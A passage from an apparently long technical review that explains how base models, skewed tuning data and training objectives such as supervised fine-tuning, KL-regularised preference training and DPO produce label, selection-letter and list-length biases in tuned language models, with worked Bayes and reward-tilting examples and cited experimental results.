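Much of this gap arose because many models wrote a number when the prompt told them to write a letter, and Lim and Lim counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the right symbol. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, 99% of answers were valid labels when the options had numbers, compared with 51% when they had letters.

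A preference for familiar symbols might explain why Roman numerals did worst, but it does not clearly explain the large gap between numbers and letters. Lim and Lim compared five tuned models with their base versions, testing each with no examples and with three. Tuning raised average accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons, but it narrowed the gap between label styles in five and widened it in the other five. The base models already had such gaps, so the original training probably contributed to them.

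### Yes-or-no questions

In Bhatt and Ivanova's comparison, described earlier, the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B was much less biased towards one answer than the base version on balanced yes-or-no reading questions.

Kumar's test also used yes-or-no questions, but it cannot show whether a model says "yes" too often in general, because choosing a cutoff from labelled articles removes most of any such bias. The remaining bias is mainly a tendency to say "yes" more readily about some topics than others, and the tuned version of LLaDA showed less of this tendency.

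The survey questions show how a preference for a letter can look like a preference for "yes" or "no". One asked whether the person had given birth in the past year, and most people in the census answered "no". Another asked the person's sex, which divides people almost evenly. A base model's answers were spread similarly on both questions, because they depended more on the letters than on the content. After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the orders of the answer choices, the base models' answers were split almost evenly. The tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, which suggests that they depended more on the content.

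### Labels that are common in the tuning data

Of the three meanings, this is the only one in which tuning could still be causing a preference for frequent labels. The evidence contradicts the claim for labels that are common in the prompt, since tuned models reacted less to uneven examples. It doesn't support the claim for common words. In surveys, the preference for "A" was about as strong before tuning, and in tests of knowledge it weakened or shifted to other letters after tuning.

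How a model is tuned seems to affect its selection bias. Vicuna v1.5 13B and Meta's own chat model are both tuned versions of Llama 2 13B. In the MMLU test by Zheng and colleagues, selection bias was 7.5 points in the base model, 8.2 in Vicuna and 14.3 in Meta's chat model. Since both tuned models started from the same base, the difference between them must come from how their developers tuned them.

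The labels in the two sets of tuning data could explain this difference, but the training method could explain it equally well, since Meta used preference training and Vicuna's developers did not. None of these comparisons included a count of the labels in the tuning data. Falcon 40B's shift towards D would support the claim if D was often the correct answer in its tuning examples, and would count against it if D was rarely correct.

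## Do the biases come from the tuning data?

Tuning data can bias a model. When researchers tuned models on a single task with one dominant label, the models often overused that label. Models tuned on shorter answers also wrote less. There is less evidence that the much broader data used to tune general-purpose chatbots has such effects. When researchers swapped tuning data between two base models, the tuned models' cognitive biases depended more on the base model than on the data.

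### How a skewed mix of labels shifts a decision

Suppose a model sorts security alerts into "routine" and "urgent", and 80% of its tuning examples are routine. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label y given an input x is

P(y | x) = P(x | y) P(y) / Σ P(x | y′) P(y′)

P(y) is the label prior, here 0.8 for "routine" and 0.2 for "urgent". P(x | y) is how likely the input would be if y were the true label. Dividing the equation for one label by the equation for the other cancels the sum:

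P(urgent | x) / P(routine | x) = [P(x | urgent) / P(x | routine)] × [P(urgent) / P(routine)]

The first ratio on the right is the strength of the evidence, and the second is the effect of the label mix. If an alert contains a phrase that is three times as common in urgent alerts as in routine ones, the evidence favours "urgent" by 3 to 1. The odds of "urgent" are then 3 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.75, or a probability of 0.75/1.75 = 0.43, so the model answers "routine". With a balanced mix, the probability of "urgent" would be 0.75. With the 80/20 mix, the evidence must be stronger than 4 to 1 before the model answers "urgent".

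Fine-tuning teaches a model this prior because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the examples. If a model ignored the alerts and gave "routine" the same probability p every time, its loss on 100 examples, 80 of them labelled "routine", would be −80 log p − 20 log(1 − p), which is smallest when p = 0.8.

The model's answers can be even more skewed than its data. Suppose 80% of the alerts in its examples are routine, and each alert contains one clue that points to the correct label 75% of the time. A clue pointing to "urgent" is then 3 to 1 evidence, which is too weak to outweigh the 4 to 1 odds that an alert is routine, so the model calls every alert routine.

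If new alerts have the same mix, this strategy is the most accurate available, because it is right 80% of the time, compared with 75% for following the clue. It is a poor strategy if the mix changes or if missing an urgent alert is much worse than raising a false alarm.

### Tuning on one skewed task

Wang, Kurfalı and Iacovazzi (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination*, found a similar pattern with real cyber threat reports that security experts had labelled low, medium or high. Of the 1,136 reports in the training data, 68% were low, 22% medium and 10% high, and the test reports had almost the same mix. Models tuned on all the training reports answered "Low" in more than 90% of test cases.

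The researchers then tuned the models on a balanced set with 111 reports for each level. After this tuning, Llama 3.3 70B's F1 averaged 0.57 across the three levels, compared with 0.27 before any tuning on the task. Its accuracy was 70.4%, only slightly above the 68.3% it would have scored by always answering "Low".

The balanced set was less than a third the size of the full one, so the two rounds of tuning differed in more than their label mix. But tuning on the full set had clearly changed the direction of the bias. Before that, the models had overused "Medium" and "High". They were already instruction-tuned, and Wang and colleagues suggest that general safety training had made them cautious, but did not test this by comparing them with their base versions.

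Other studies also link rare labels in the tuning data to poor results on those labels. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) reports that models tuned on a realistic, uneven mix of labels did worse on those with few examples. In *HealthSLM-Bench* (2025), a test of small models on health data from phones and wearable devices, oversampling the rare labels brought some models' answers closer to the true mix, but Qwen2.5 1.5B still overused one label on each of two groups of tasks.

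A skewed mix does not always do harm. In *Taxonomy of Comprehensive Safety for Clinical Agents* (2025), researchers trained five versions of BERT to sort queries into 21 categories, each time using 10,500 examples that were either balanced or in their natural, highly skewed mix. Some models did slightly better with the skewed data, which also consistently gave higher scores on a measure of how well a model ranks queries within each category.

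A model can rank queries in the right order and still have a label bias. If it gives a common category too much probability on every query, it may choose that category too often. BERT models also do not follow general instructions, so the result may not apply to chatbots.

### Habits that carry over to other tasks

A skewed task in the tuning data can bias a general-purpose model only if the habit it teaches spreads to other tasks. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, looked for this kind of spread in Llama 3.2 3B, a base model. They used LoRA to tune nine copies of the model, each on 10,000 examples from a different dataset, and tested every copy on all the tasks. They tuned a tenth copy on a rebalanced version of one dataset.

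That dataset contained product reviews from the online shop Flipkart. Of these reviews, 81% were positive, 14% negative and 5% neutral. Krishna and colleagues raised the share of negative reviews to 50%, then compared the two Flipkart models on tasks on which the models had not been tuned. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Tuning data | Detecting toxic text | Judging film reviews |
|---|---|---|
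| None | 38.45 | 51.45 |
| Flipkart, original mix | 39.10 | 77.15 |
| Flipkart, rebalanced | 50.05 | 57.80 |

Rebalancing the tuning data raised accuracy by 11 points on toxic text and lowered it by 19 points on film reviews. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a balanced mix may help with tasks that need an unbiased model, and that the original mix may have suited the film reviews because the two had similar label distributions.

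The figures do not support this explanation well. Both test sets had two labels, each correct half the time, so the film reviews did not share Flipkart's skew, and 50.05% on toxic text is no better than guessing. The lower scores on toxic text were below chance, possibly because some answers were not valid labels. If so, rebalancing may only have made valid answers more common.

Review length is a more plausible explanation for the film results. Flipkart's negative reviews tend to be longer than its positive ones, while positive and negative film reviews have similar lengths. A model that had learned to associate long reviews with complaints would call too many film reviews negative. Both Flipkart models did this, and the rebalanced one did it more, perhaps because balancing the labels showed it more long negative reviews and strengthened the association. Krishna and colleagues did not test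 this explanation by matching the lengths of positive and negative reviews.

Some biases do not come from how often each label appears in the tuning data. The copy tuned on toxic text classified more Flipkart reviews as "neutral" than the copy tuned on film reviews, although neither tuning dataset had a neutral label. Krishna and colleagues suggest that judging toxicity made the model more sensitive to ambiguous language, while film reviews trained it to give definite verdicts.

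Answer length also carried over in part from the tuning data. Copies tuned to write longer answers, such as computer code, often answered other tasks at a length between the base model's usual length and that of the tuning data. Tuning on labels mostly left the length of longer answers unchanged, although these answers were longer after tuning on the toxic-text dataset than after tuning on the other label datasets.

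These results come from copies of one small model, each tuned on a single narrow task. A chatbot is tuned on many tasks, and the biases from different tasks might cancel out.

### Skewed answer keys and option letters

Multiple-choice questions written by a language model can bring a skewed answer key into tuning data. In *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (2025), GPT-4o put the correct answer at B or C about 80% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favoured B, while Gemini models favoured B and C. Tuning a model on such questions without shuffling the options would skew its label prior. Neither paper tests how that would affect the model's own answers.

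In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured selection bias after tuning on multiple-choice questions. They tuned Llama 2 7B and 13B on 99,842 questions from the training data for MMLU, then moved every correct answer in the test to the same letter. The table shows accuracy in percent and the share of training questions for which each letter was correct.

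| | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, tuned | 54.6 | 65.7 | 45.6 | 58.4 | 47.8 |
| Llama 2 13B, tuned | 59.2 | 54.8 | 64.6 | 56.3 | 61.5 |
| Share of the training key | – | 22.2 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 25.1 |

The 7B model favoured A, which was the least common correct answer in its training data. The 13B model was trained on the same questions but did worst when the answer was A and best when it was B, so the answer key alone cannot explain both preferences. Similarly, the numbers OLMo favoured were no more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones.

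Xue and colleagues nevertheless argue that the bias depends on the tuning data, partly because it differed between datasets. On MMLU, moving the answers changed accuracy by an average of 7.7 points for the 7B model and 3.8 for the 13B model. When they tuned and tested the models on CommonsenseQA, which has a more even answer key, the changes were only 1.3 and 2.8 points. But the models also answered about 80% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly, far more than on MMLU, so they were probably uncertain less often, and a letter preference would have changed fewer answers. Testing both sets of tuned models on the same questions would separate these explanations.

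Changing the tuning data reduced the bias. When Xue and colleagues added a copy of each MMLU question with its options shuffled, the average change for the 7B model fell from 7.7 to 2.7 points, while accuracy stayed about the same. The correct answers were already spread fairly evenly across the letters in the original data, so the benefit probably came more from showing the model the same options under different letters than from balancing the letters.

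This shows that tuning data can reduce a bias, but the bias may have existed before tuning. Zheng and colleagues found strong selection bias in the base version of Llama 2 7B.

Tuning on ordinary exam questions can also reduce a preference for certain letters. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on practice questions for the US bar exam. Before tuning, Llama 2 chose C too often, and Llama 3 chose C and D too often. These preferences weakened with more training questions, and Llama 2's choices were close to balanced with 75 to 125 questions per area of law.

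Llama 2's average accuracy never rose above 37%, so it still made more than enough errors for a strong bias to show. However, about 43% of its responses before tuning did not follow the required format, which makes the initial bias harder to measure. Fernandes and colleagues do not report how often each letter was correct in the training questions, so the models may have learned either to rely more on the content or to reproduce a fairly even answer key.

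### The length of the example answers

The clearest evidence that tuning data affect length concerns word counts. In *LongWriter* (2024), researchers removed answers longer than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words from the tuning data. The resulting models' longest outputs were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, so the models could write answers little or no longer than the longest ones they had seen in tuning.

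Lists could work in the same way. Suppose the tuning data contain 1,000 lists, of which 400 have three items, 400 have five and 200 have ten. The probability of stopping is 40% after the third item and 67% after the fifth, because 400 of the 600 lists that continue past three items end at five. If a model learned only these frequencies, greedy decoding would end every list at five items, although 20% of the examples had ten.

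A real model also uses the question, which can outweigh this prior just as a strong clue can outweigh a label prior. In this example, the prior odds favour stopping after the fifth item by 2 to 1, so the model would continue only if the question favoured a longer list by more than that.

No published experiment appears to have varied the number of items in tuning lists and measured the effect on other lists. The word limits in *LongWriter* are the nearest substitute, but they do not show whether a model would leave out correct items, because a model could list eight states in a few words or use 500 words to describe three.

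Tuning a model on lists does not always make its own lists too short or too long. *Rethinking Scale* (2024) reports on a Llama 2 7B model tuned on 76,110 examples to assign subject categories to research datasets. The model chose exactly the right categories for 90.3% of the test datasets, and its errors were almost evenly divided between too many categories and too few. This suggests that a model can learn the right list length from suitable examples, at least for very short lists, since almost none of the datasets had more than a few categories.

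### Swapping tuning data between models

All these experiments tested the effect of changing the tuning data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* compared the effect of the data with that of the base model. The researchers used two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, and the instruction dataset developers had used to tune each one. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists mainly of conversations, while T5's dataset, Flan, combines more than 1,000 language tasks.

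They tuned each base model on each dataset, which gave four combinations. The two models tuned on Flan should have similar biases if the biases come from the tuning data, and the two versions of OLMo should have similar biases if they come from the base model.

The researchers repeated each combination with three random seeds, which determine chance features of training such as the order of the examples. They then scored every tuned model on 32 cognitive biases, from −1 to 1, by how far an irrelevant feature of the prompt changed the model's answers. The table shows the scores for three of these biases, averaged over the seeds.

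| Bias | OLMo on Tulu-2 | OLMo on Flan | T5 on Tulu-2 | T5 on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The framing effect, in which a model's answer changes with the wording of the same facts, varied with the base model, as did belief bias on valid arguments. Loss aversion varied with the tuning data, and both models tuned on Tulu-2 scored higher. Chance could easily produce one such pattern among 32 biases, so how the models group across all the biases is better evidence than any single bias.

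To measure that grouping, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and calculated the distances between points. One of their measures was the silhouette score. For each model, it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other models in its group, and b is the average distance to the models in the other group. The average over all the models is near 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap.

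The base model mattered more than the tuning data, but the tuning data also had some effect. The score was 0.104 (statistically significant) when the researchers grouped the models by base model, 0.028 (not significant) when they grouped them by tuning data, and 0.014 for random groups. When they used more detailed data, with a separate score for each test scenario, the score was 0.066 for the base model and 0.034 for the tuning data, both significant. All the scores were low, so even the groups with the same base model overlapped considerably.

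The seeds also made a large difference to some biases. For OLMo tuned on Tulu-2, the score for status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, was −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 in the three runs. Most of the comparisons of list length and label choice have only one tuned version of each base model, so a chance result of training could look like an effect of tuning.

This experiment may overstate how much the base model matters. The researchers used LoRA and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, which may have weakened the effect of the tuning data. The developers' own Flan-tuned version of T5 had scored 0.50 for belief bias on valid arguments, compared with 0.10 in the table. However, six fully tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, made by other developers, also grouped by base model.

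The other problem is that OLMo and T5 differ in network design as well as original training data, so the experiment cannot show which feature of the base models produced the biases.

Even if the base model plays a larger role in the bias, the bias may not be visible before tuning. Base OLMo scored 0.04 for belief bias on valid arguments, while the version tuned by its developers scored −0.32. The researchers propose that pretraining creates a hidden tendency that tuning then brings out.

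*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* offers some support for this idea. On questions that the model could answer correctly, misleading cues changed 5.3% of its answers before supervised fine-tuning and 57.7% after. A pattern of internal activity linked to these changes already existed in base models, but tuning made it three to five times stronger. For most kinds of cue, however, the base models' activations showed little trace of the effect.

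### Does this apply to labels and lists?

The swapping experiment did not measure list length or label bias. Its scores, like those in *Instructed to Bias*, would miss most label bias, because a preference that is present both with and without the misleading feature largely cancels out.

Tuning data may well matter more for list length than for cognitive biases. Base models often keep writing after an answer is complete, so chatbots must learn much of when to stop from tuning. The word limits in *LongWriter* had a large, direct effect on output length. The role of tuning data in label preferences is less certain, because base models already have strong preferences, and tuning on the same data changed them in different directions.

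The base model and the tuning data can both matter, and their relative importance may depend on how many relevant examples the data contain. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Prior Barriers*, describe this mathematically by treating fine-tuning as a form of Bayesian updating. They define a prior barrier, B, as the logarithm of how strongly the base model favours a rival pattern of answers over the desired one. After tuning on n examples, the support that remains for rivals is at most proportional to

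e^(B − nε/8)

where ε is the average evidence that each example provides against the closest rival. The formula holds once n is large enough. If the base model favours a rival by 20 to 1, B is about 3. With an ε of 0.5, the model would need about 8 × 3 / 0.5 = 48 more examples to reach the same limit as if it had started with no preference.

This could explain why about a thousand threat reports reversed a bias while hundreds of thousands of general examples left many cognitive biases in place. Every threat report gave evidence about the same three labels, whereas few examples in a general dataset may be relevant to any one cognitive bias. However, the theory simplifies how models learn, and its experiments are about selecting tuning examples, not about label bias or list length.

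## Do the biases come from the training objective?

The training objective can change list length even when the training data contain no mistakes. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model the mix of lengths in its examples, and greedy decoding can turn that mix into lists that are always short. Preference training can turn a slight preference for longer or shorter answers into a strong one. Researchers who trained models on the same data with different objectives found differences in the length and variety of answers, but did not measure how many items the models put in open-ended lists.

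### What supervised fine-tuning does to list length

As with labels, the training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its examples. If a prompt gives no clue to how long the list should be, the best-fitting stop probability after item k is therefore

s = m / N

where N is the number of training lists that reach item k, and m is the number that end there.

In a constructed example, 60% of the training lists have three items, 25% have five and 15% have ten. The best-fitting probability of stopping is 60% after the third item and, for lists that reach a fifth item, 62.5% after the fifth.

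Sampling from this model reproduces the training mix and averages 4.55 items. Greedy decoding always stops at three items, because stopping there is more probable than continuing. If the training lists were all complete and new questions have the same mix of correct lengths, the greedy lists will be 1.55 items too short on average, even though the model's probabilities match the training data.

Greedy decoding would still give the right length more often than sampling, on 60% of questions. A sampled length matches the correct one by chance, with a probability of 0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15², or 44.5%.

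A different mix of list lengths in the training data would make greedy lists too long. If lists of every length from one to ten were equally common, the probability of stopping would be 10% after the first item and would not reach 50% until after the ninth. Greedy decoding would then write at least nine items, although the training lists average 5.5.

There is some evidence that supervised fine-tuning teaches models the proportions in their data. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often two of a model's answers to the same prompt matched, and divided this by the rate in human data. A ratio above 1 means that the model repeats itself too much. They further tuned four instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the models started with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, and with enough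 examples all four came close to 1. For solutions to programming problems, they measured similarity instead of matches. The models' ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1 from above and below.

But a real model may overshoot the best-fitting probability. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions. When the model already knew the material, its accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps but its confidence kept rising. They then added a term to the loss that discouraged high confidence on known material. Across several tasks, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. A model could become overconfident about stopping in the same way, but the researchers did not test this.

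### How preference training magnifies a small reward

Preference training usually starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, called the reference model. The standard objective is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Here p and p_ref are the answer probabilities of the trained and reference models. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises that divergence.

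If the reward depends only on the number of items n, the quantity to maximise is

Σ p(n) r(n) − β Σ p(n) log[p(n) / p_ref(n)]

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one length to another must bring no gain. This requires r(n) − β log[p(n) / p_ref(n)] to be the same for every length, and rearranging gives

p(n) ∝ p_ref(n) exp(r(n) / β)

The symbol ∝ means that the results must be divided by their total to sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula for whole answers and describes it as exponentially tilting the starting model by the reward.

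Suppose the reference model in the constructed example has the 60/25/15 mix and β is 0.2. A reward of 0.1 per item multiplies the probabilities of three, five and ten items by about 4.5, 12.2 and 148 before normalization. A penalty of 0.1 per item divides them by the same factors.

| | Three items | Five items | Ten items | Average when sampling | Greedy length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 25% | 15% | 4.55 | 3 |
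| Reward of 0.1 per item | 10% | 11% | 80% | 8.78 | 10 |
| Penalty of 0.1 per item | 86% | 13% | 1% | 3.31 | 3 |

Even a reward of 0.04 per item would make ten-item lists about as common as three-item ones.

The effect grows quickly as β falls. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two answers that start equally probable and differ in reward by 0.1. With β at 0.001, which the paper describes as common, the higher-reward answer ends up 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. Training may stop well before a model reaches this point, so the formula predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

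### Do judges reward longer lists?

People and reward models tend to prefer longer answers and list-formatted answers, but neither preference is quite the same as a reward for each extra item.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared the answers that judges chose with those they rejected. In a large set of real conversations, the answers people preferred averaged 192 words and those they rejected averaged 160. In another dataset, the answers GPT-4 preferred averaged 325 words and those it rejected averaged 239. Both people and GPT-4 also favoured answers containing lists.

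To isolate the effect of formatting, the researchers copied 200 answers containing lists and removed the list formatting from the copies. An unbiased judge would choose the list version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose it in 76% of cases, counting ties as half, and the rates for six other preference models ranged from 50% to 93.5%.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that they differed mainly in one feature. They report that preference models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. Reward models disagreed with the human majority about structure in only about 15% of cases, so most people seem to like lists too.

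But a structured answer in this test does not necessarily contain more items. In one example, the plain answer names three benefits of exercise in a sentence, and the structured answer numbers the same three. The vagueness test comes closer to showing whether reward models favor more items, because it compares an answer that makes many general claims with one that makes a few specific ones. Reward models chose the vague answer more often than people did, and disagreed with the human majority in more than half of cases. But the answers also differed in how specific they were, so the number of claims may not explain the reward models' choices.

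A preference for length can be reasonable. Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 longest answers in a dataset of 52,000. Compared with a model tuned on the full dataset, GPT-4 preferred this model in 68% of comparisons and the full-dataset model in 20%. Shen checked 50 of the wins. In 33, both answers met the request about equally well, and Shen agreed with GPT-4 that the extra detail made the winner more helpful. In four, GPT-4 had chosen the worse answer because it was more detailed.

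Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that very short lists became more common after tuning, although the different prompts may explain this. They suggest that tuned models sometimes list too few items in favour of more structured output. If judges simply rewarded every extra item, very short lists should have become rarer. Judges may also penalise wrong items, which would discourage a model from listing doubtful ones.

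### From a judge's preference to a model's habit

A few biased comparisons can change a reward model considerably. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained a reward model on 71,600 pairs of answers from which they had removed all lists, and it chose list versions 51% of the time. Adding about 100 pairs in which the list version won raised the rate to 71.5%, and adding about 500 raised it to 77.5%.

They then used several reward models to train Llama 3 8B with DPO. Every resulting model used more bold text and lists than before, including the one whose reward model was trained on data without lists. Removing lists from the preference data was therefore not enough to prevent the increase.

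The formula shows how a moderate preference can have such an effect. In a sample of the reward models' training data, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two answers was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Suppose a reward model learns exactly this preference, and the answers differ in no other way. The odds in favour of structure are then 0.655/0.345, or 1.9 to 1. Because the objective divides the reward by β, it raises these odds to the power 1/β. With β at 0.2, the odds become 1.9⁵, or about 25 to 1, so a model that had used lists in half its answers would use them in 96%.

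The training procedure also affects format bias. Offline DPO trains a model on one fixed batch of its own earlier answers, while online methods generate and score new answers as the model changes. With the same reward model and the same number of scored prompts, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that both online DPO and PPO, another reinforcement learning method, produced more format bias than offline DPO. Online DPO reached the offline level of bias with a third as many prompts. The online models also learned from different answers, so the difference can't be attributed to the objective alone.

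### Length in the DPO formula

DPO can also favour length because of the way it scores an answer. It compares the trained and reference models' probabilities for every token and adds up the results:

Σ log[p(token) / p_ref(token)]

If training has raised this log-ratio to 0.01 for every token, an answer of 100 tokens scores 1 and an answer of 300 tokens scores 3. The longer answer scores higher only because it has more tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, describes a version of DPO that avoids this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens, so both answers would score 0.01. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) states that ordinary DPO responds most strongly to pairs whose answers differ greatly in length, which can lead a model to learn the length preference ahead of other qualities.

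The training objective can change the length of answers even when the preference data stays the same. The clearest test is in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), which reports on versions of Tülu 2 13B trained on the same data with nearly identical settings. The version trained with length-normalised DPO wrote answers 19% shorter than a version trained with DPO plus the supervised loss. However, shorter answers may still contain as many items.

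Longer answers can also make DPO look more effective than it is. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), DPO raised the win rate of Tülu 2 7B by 4.7 percentage points on a standard test, but only 3.2 points on a version that controlled for length.

### Why probability gathers on typical answers

Preference training can make a model's answers more uniform even when judges do not care about length. GX-Chen and colleagues show that if two answers earn the same reward, the best solution keeps the ratio between their probabilities unchanged. If lists of three, five and ten items all earned the same reward, the 60/25/15 mix would not change, so the objective would neither create nor correct a bias towards short lists.

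In practice, training can change a model more than the formula predicts. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either number. In all but one of the ordinary training runs, the model ended up giving only one number. In most runs that number was 1, which the starting model already preferred, but in some it was 2. The formula predicts that the starting ratio would stay the same when the rewards are equal.

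One reason is that the reward doesn't encourage variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a model that always answers 1 gets the same reward as one that gives both answers, so only the penalty for moving away from the reference model discourages the model from collapsing onto one answer. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a network may be unable to represent the ideal mix of answers exactly. In that case, if β is small, training favours a model that gives a few certainly valid answers over one that gives a wider range but is occasionally wrong.

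*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents a complete collapse at the optimum if the reference model gives every answer some probability. This guarantee is weak because an answer can have a probability above zero and still almost never appear.

These mechanisms may help explain why tuned models' random numbers were so concentrated, but rewarding all numbers equally would not normally change which number a model favours.

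Judges may also prefer typical answers. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that annotators tend to favour answers that base models find more probable, even when the answers are equally correct. Suppose this adds α log p_ref(n) to the reward for a list of n items. The formula then becomes

p(n) ∝ p_ref(n)^(1 + α/β)

If α equals β, training squares the starting probabilities, then rescales them to sum to 1. The 60/25/15 mix becomes 81/14/5, and the average list shrinks from 4.55 items to 3.6. The lists get shorter only because short lists were already typical. If most training lists had ten items, the same preference would make lists longer.

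### The same methods with different data

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks the variety of answers across three versions of Olmo 3 7B that share a base model. Think was trained on reasoning written by two other models, and Instruct on a wider range of sources. RL-Zero was trained only with reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much they differed in meaning. The table gives the results as percentages of the base model's variety.

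| Version | Change in supervised fine-tuning | Change in DPO | Change in reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training in the same order, but Think lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning while Instruct also lost a lot in DPO. The large loss in Think is consistent with the evidence that supervised fine-tuning reproduces its data, because two teacher models wrote all the examples and a model that copied them faithfully would also lack variety.

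The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct's supervised training started from the Think checkpoint. RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning does not always remove much variety, but it also improved less than the other two versions. Its stories beat the base model's in only about half of comparisons, while theirs did so in more than 97%.

Losing variety is not always harmful, because some of the lost answers were wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% remained on a programming test.

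### Objectives that preserve variety

GX-Chen and colleagues designed a reward that offsets the reference model's preferences. They choose one good answer z as an anchor, then give every other good answer y the reward

R(z) + β[log p_ref(z) − log p_ref(y)]

Answers that were rarer before training get a larger bonus. Putting this reward into the formula cancels p_ref(y), so all good answers end up equally probable.

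In many runs with this reward, the model picked 1 and 2 almost equally often when asked to choose between them, and still followed the required format. On creative questions, Qwen3 1.7B averaged 4.1 and 4.6 distinct kinds of answer with two versions of the method, compared with 3.9 and 4.0 with two standard methods. Only the larger gain clearly exceeded the statistical uncertainty, and a separate measure of differences in meaning did not improve.

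*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, so that rare successes count for more. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two other methods. DivPO keeps rare but high-quality answers when selecting preference data, and the other method gives unusual answers more weight in the objective.

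More variety does not make lists complete. If a model gave three, five and ten items equally often whatever the question, its lists would be the right length only a third of the time. For a question with one complete answer, the reward has to measure completeness.

### Rewards that score the whole list

Some methods give a single reward to a set of answers. *Poly-EPO* (2026) does this with several separate answers to the same prompt. The shared reward encourages the answers to cover different possibilities, but it does not directly teach a model to put all of those possibilities in one list.

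In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained models to list several possibilities in one answer, using 25,000 medical cases that each had a set of plausible diagnoses. They rewarded one version of Qwen3 8B for giving a single correct diagnosis, and another for each correct diagnosis in a set of three. When both were asked for three diagnoses, the first version gave an average of 0.67 correct ones per case and the second gave 0.79. Training also gave the second version practice at writing sets of three, so the reward may not account for the whole gain.

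Adding an item never lowers this reward, so training on it does not teach a model when to stop. Without the fixed limit of three, the best strategy would be to list every diagnosis with any chance of being correct.

F1 does set a limit. Suppose a list has n items, of which c are correct, and the reference has g. Adding an item with a probability q of being correct changes the expected F1 from 2c/(n + g) to 2(c + q)/(n + g + 1). This is an improvement if q is greater than c/(n + g), which is half the current F1. Different rewards therefore encourage a model to stop at different points:

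| Reward | Add an item if its chance of being correct is above |
|---|---|
| Number of correct items | 0% |
| Correct items minus wrong items | 50% |
| F1, when the list so far scores 0.8 | 40% |
| F1, when the list so far scores 0.4 | 20% |

*PinGround* (2026), which trains a model to mark every instance of an object in an image, gives the amount by which one error lowers the F1 score of an otherwise perfect answer. With n correct items, adding a wrong one lowers F1 by 1/(2n + 1), and omitting a correct one lowers it by 1/(2n − 1). For three items, the drops are 0.14 and 0.20. Ordinary supervised training scores each item separately, so it does not account for how an error's effect on F1 depends on the rest of the list.

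Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A²Search*, used an F1 reward to train models that answer questions with a search tool and may give several answers. A valid response with no correct answer earns 0.1. With at least one correct answer, it earns

1 − α(1 − F1)

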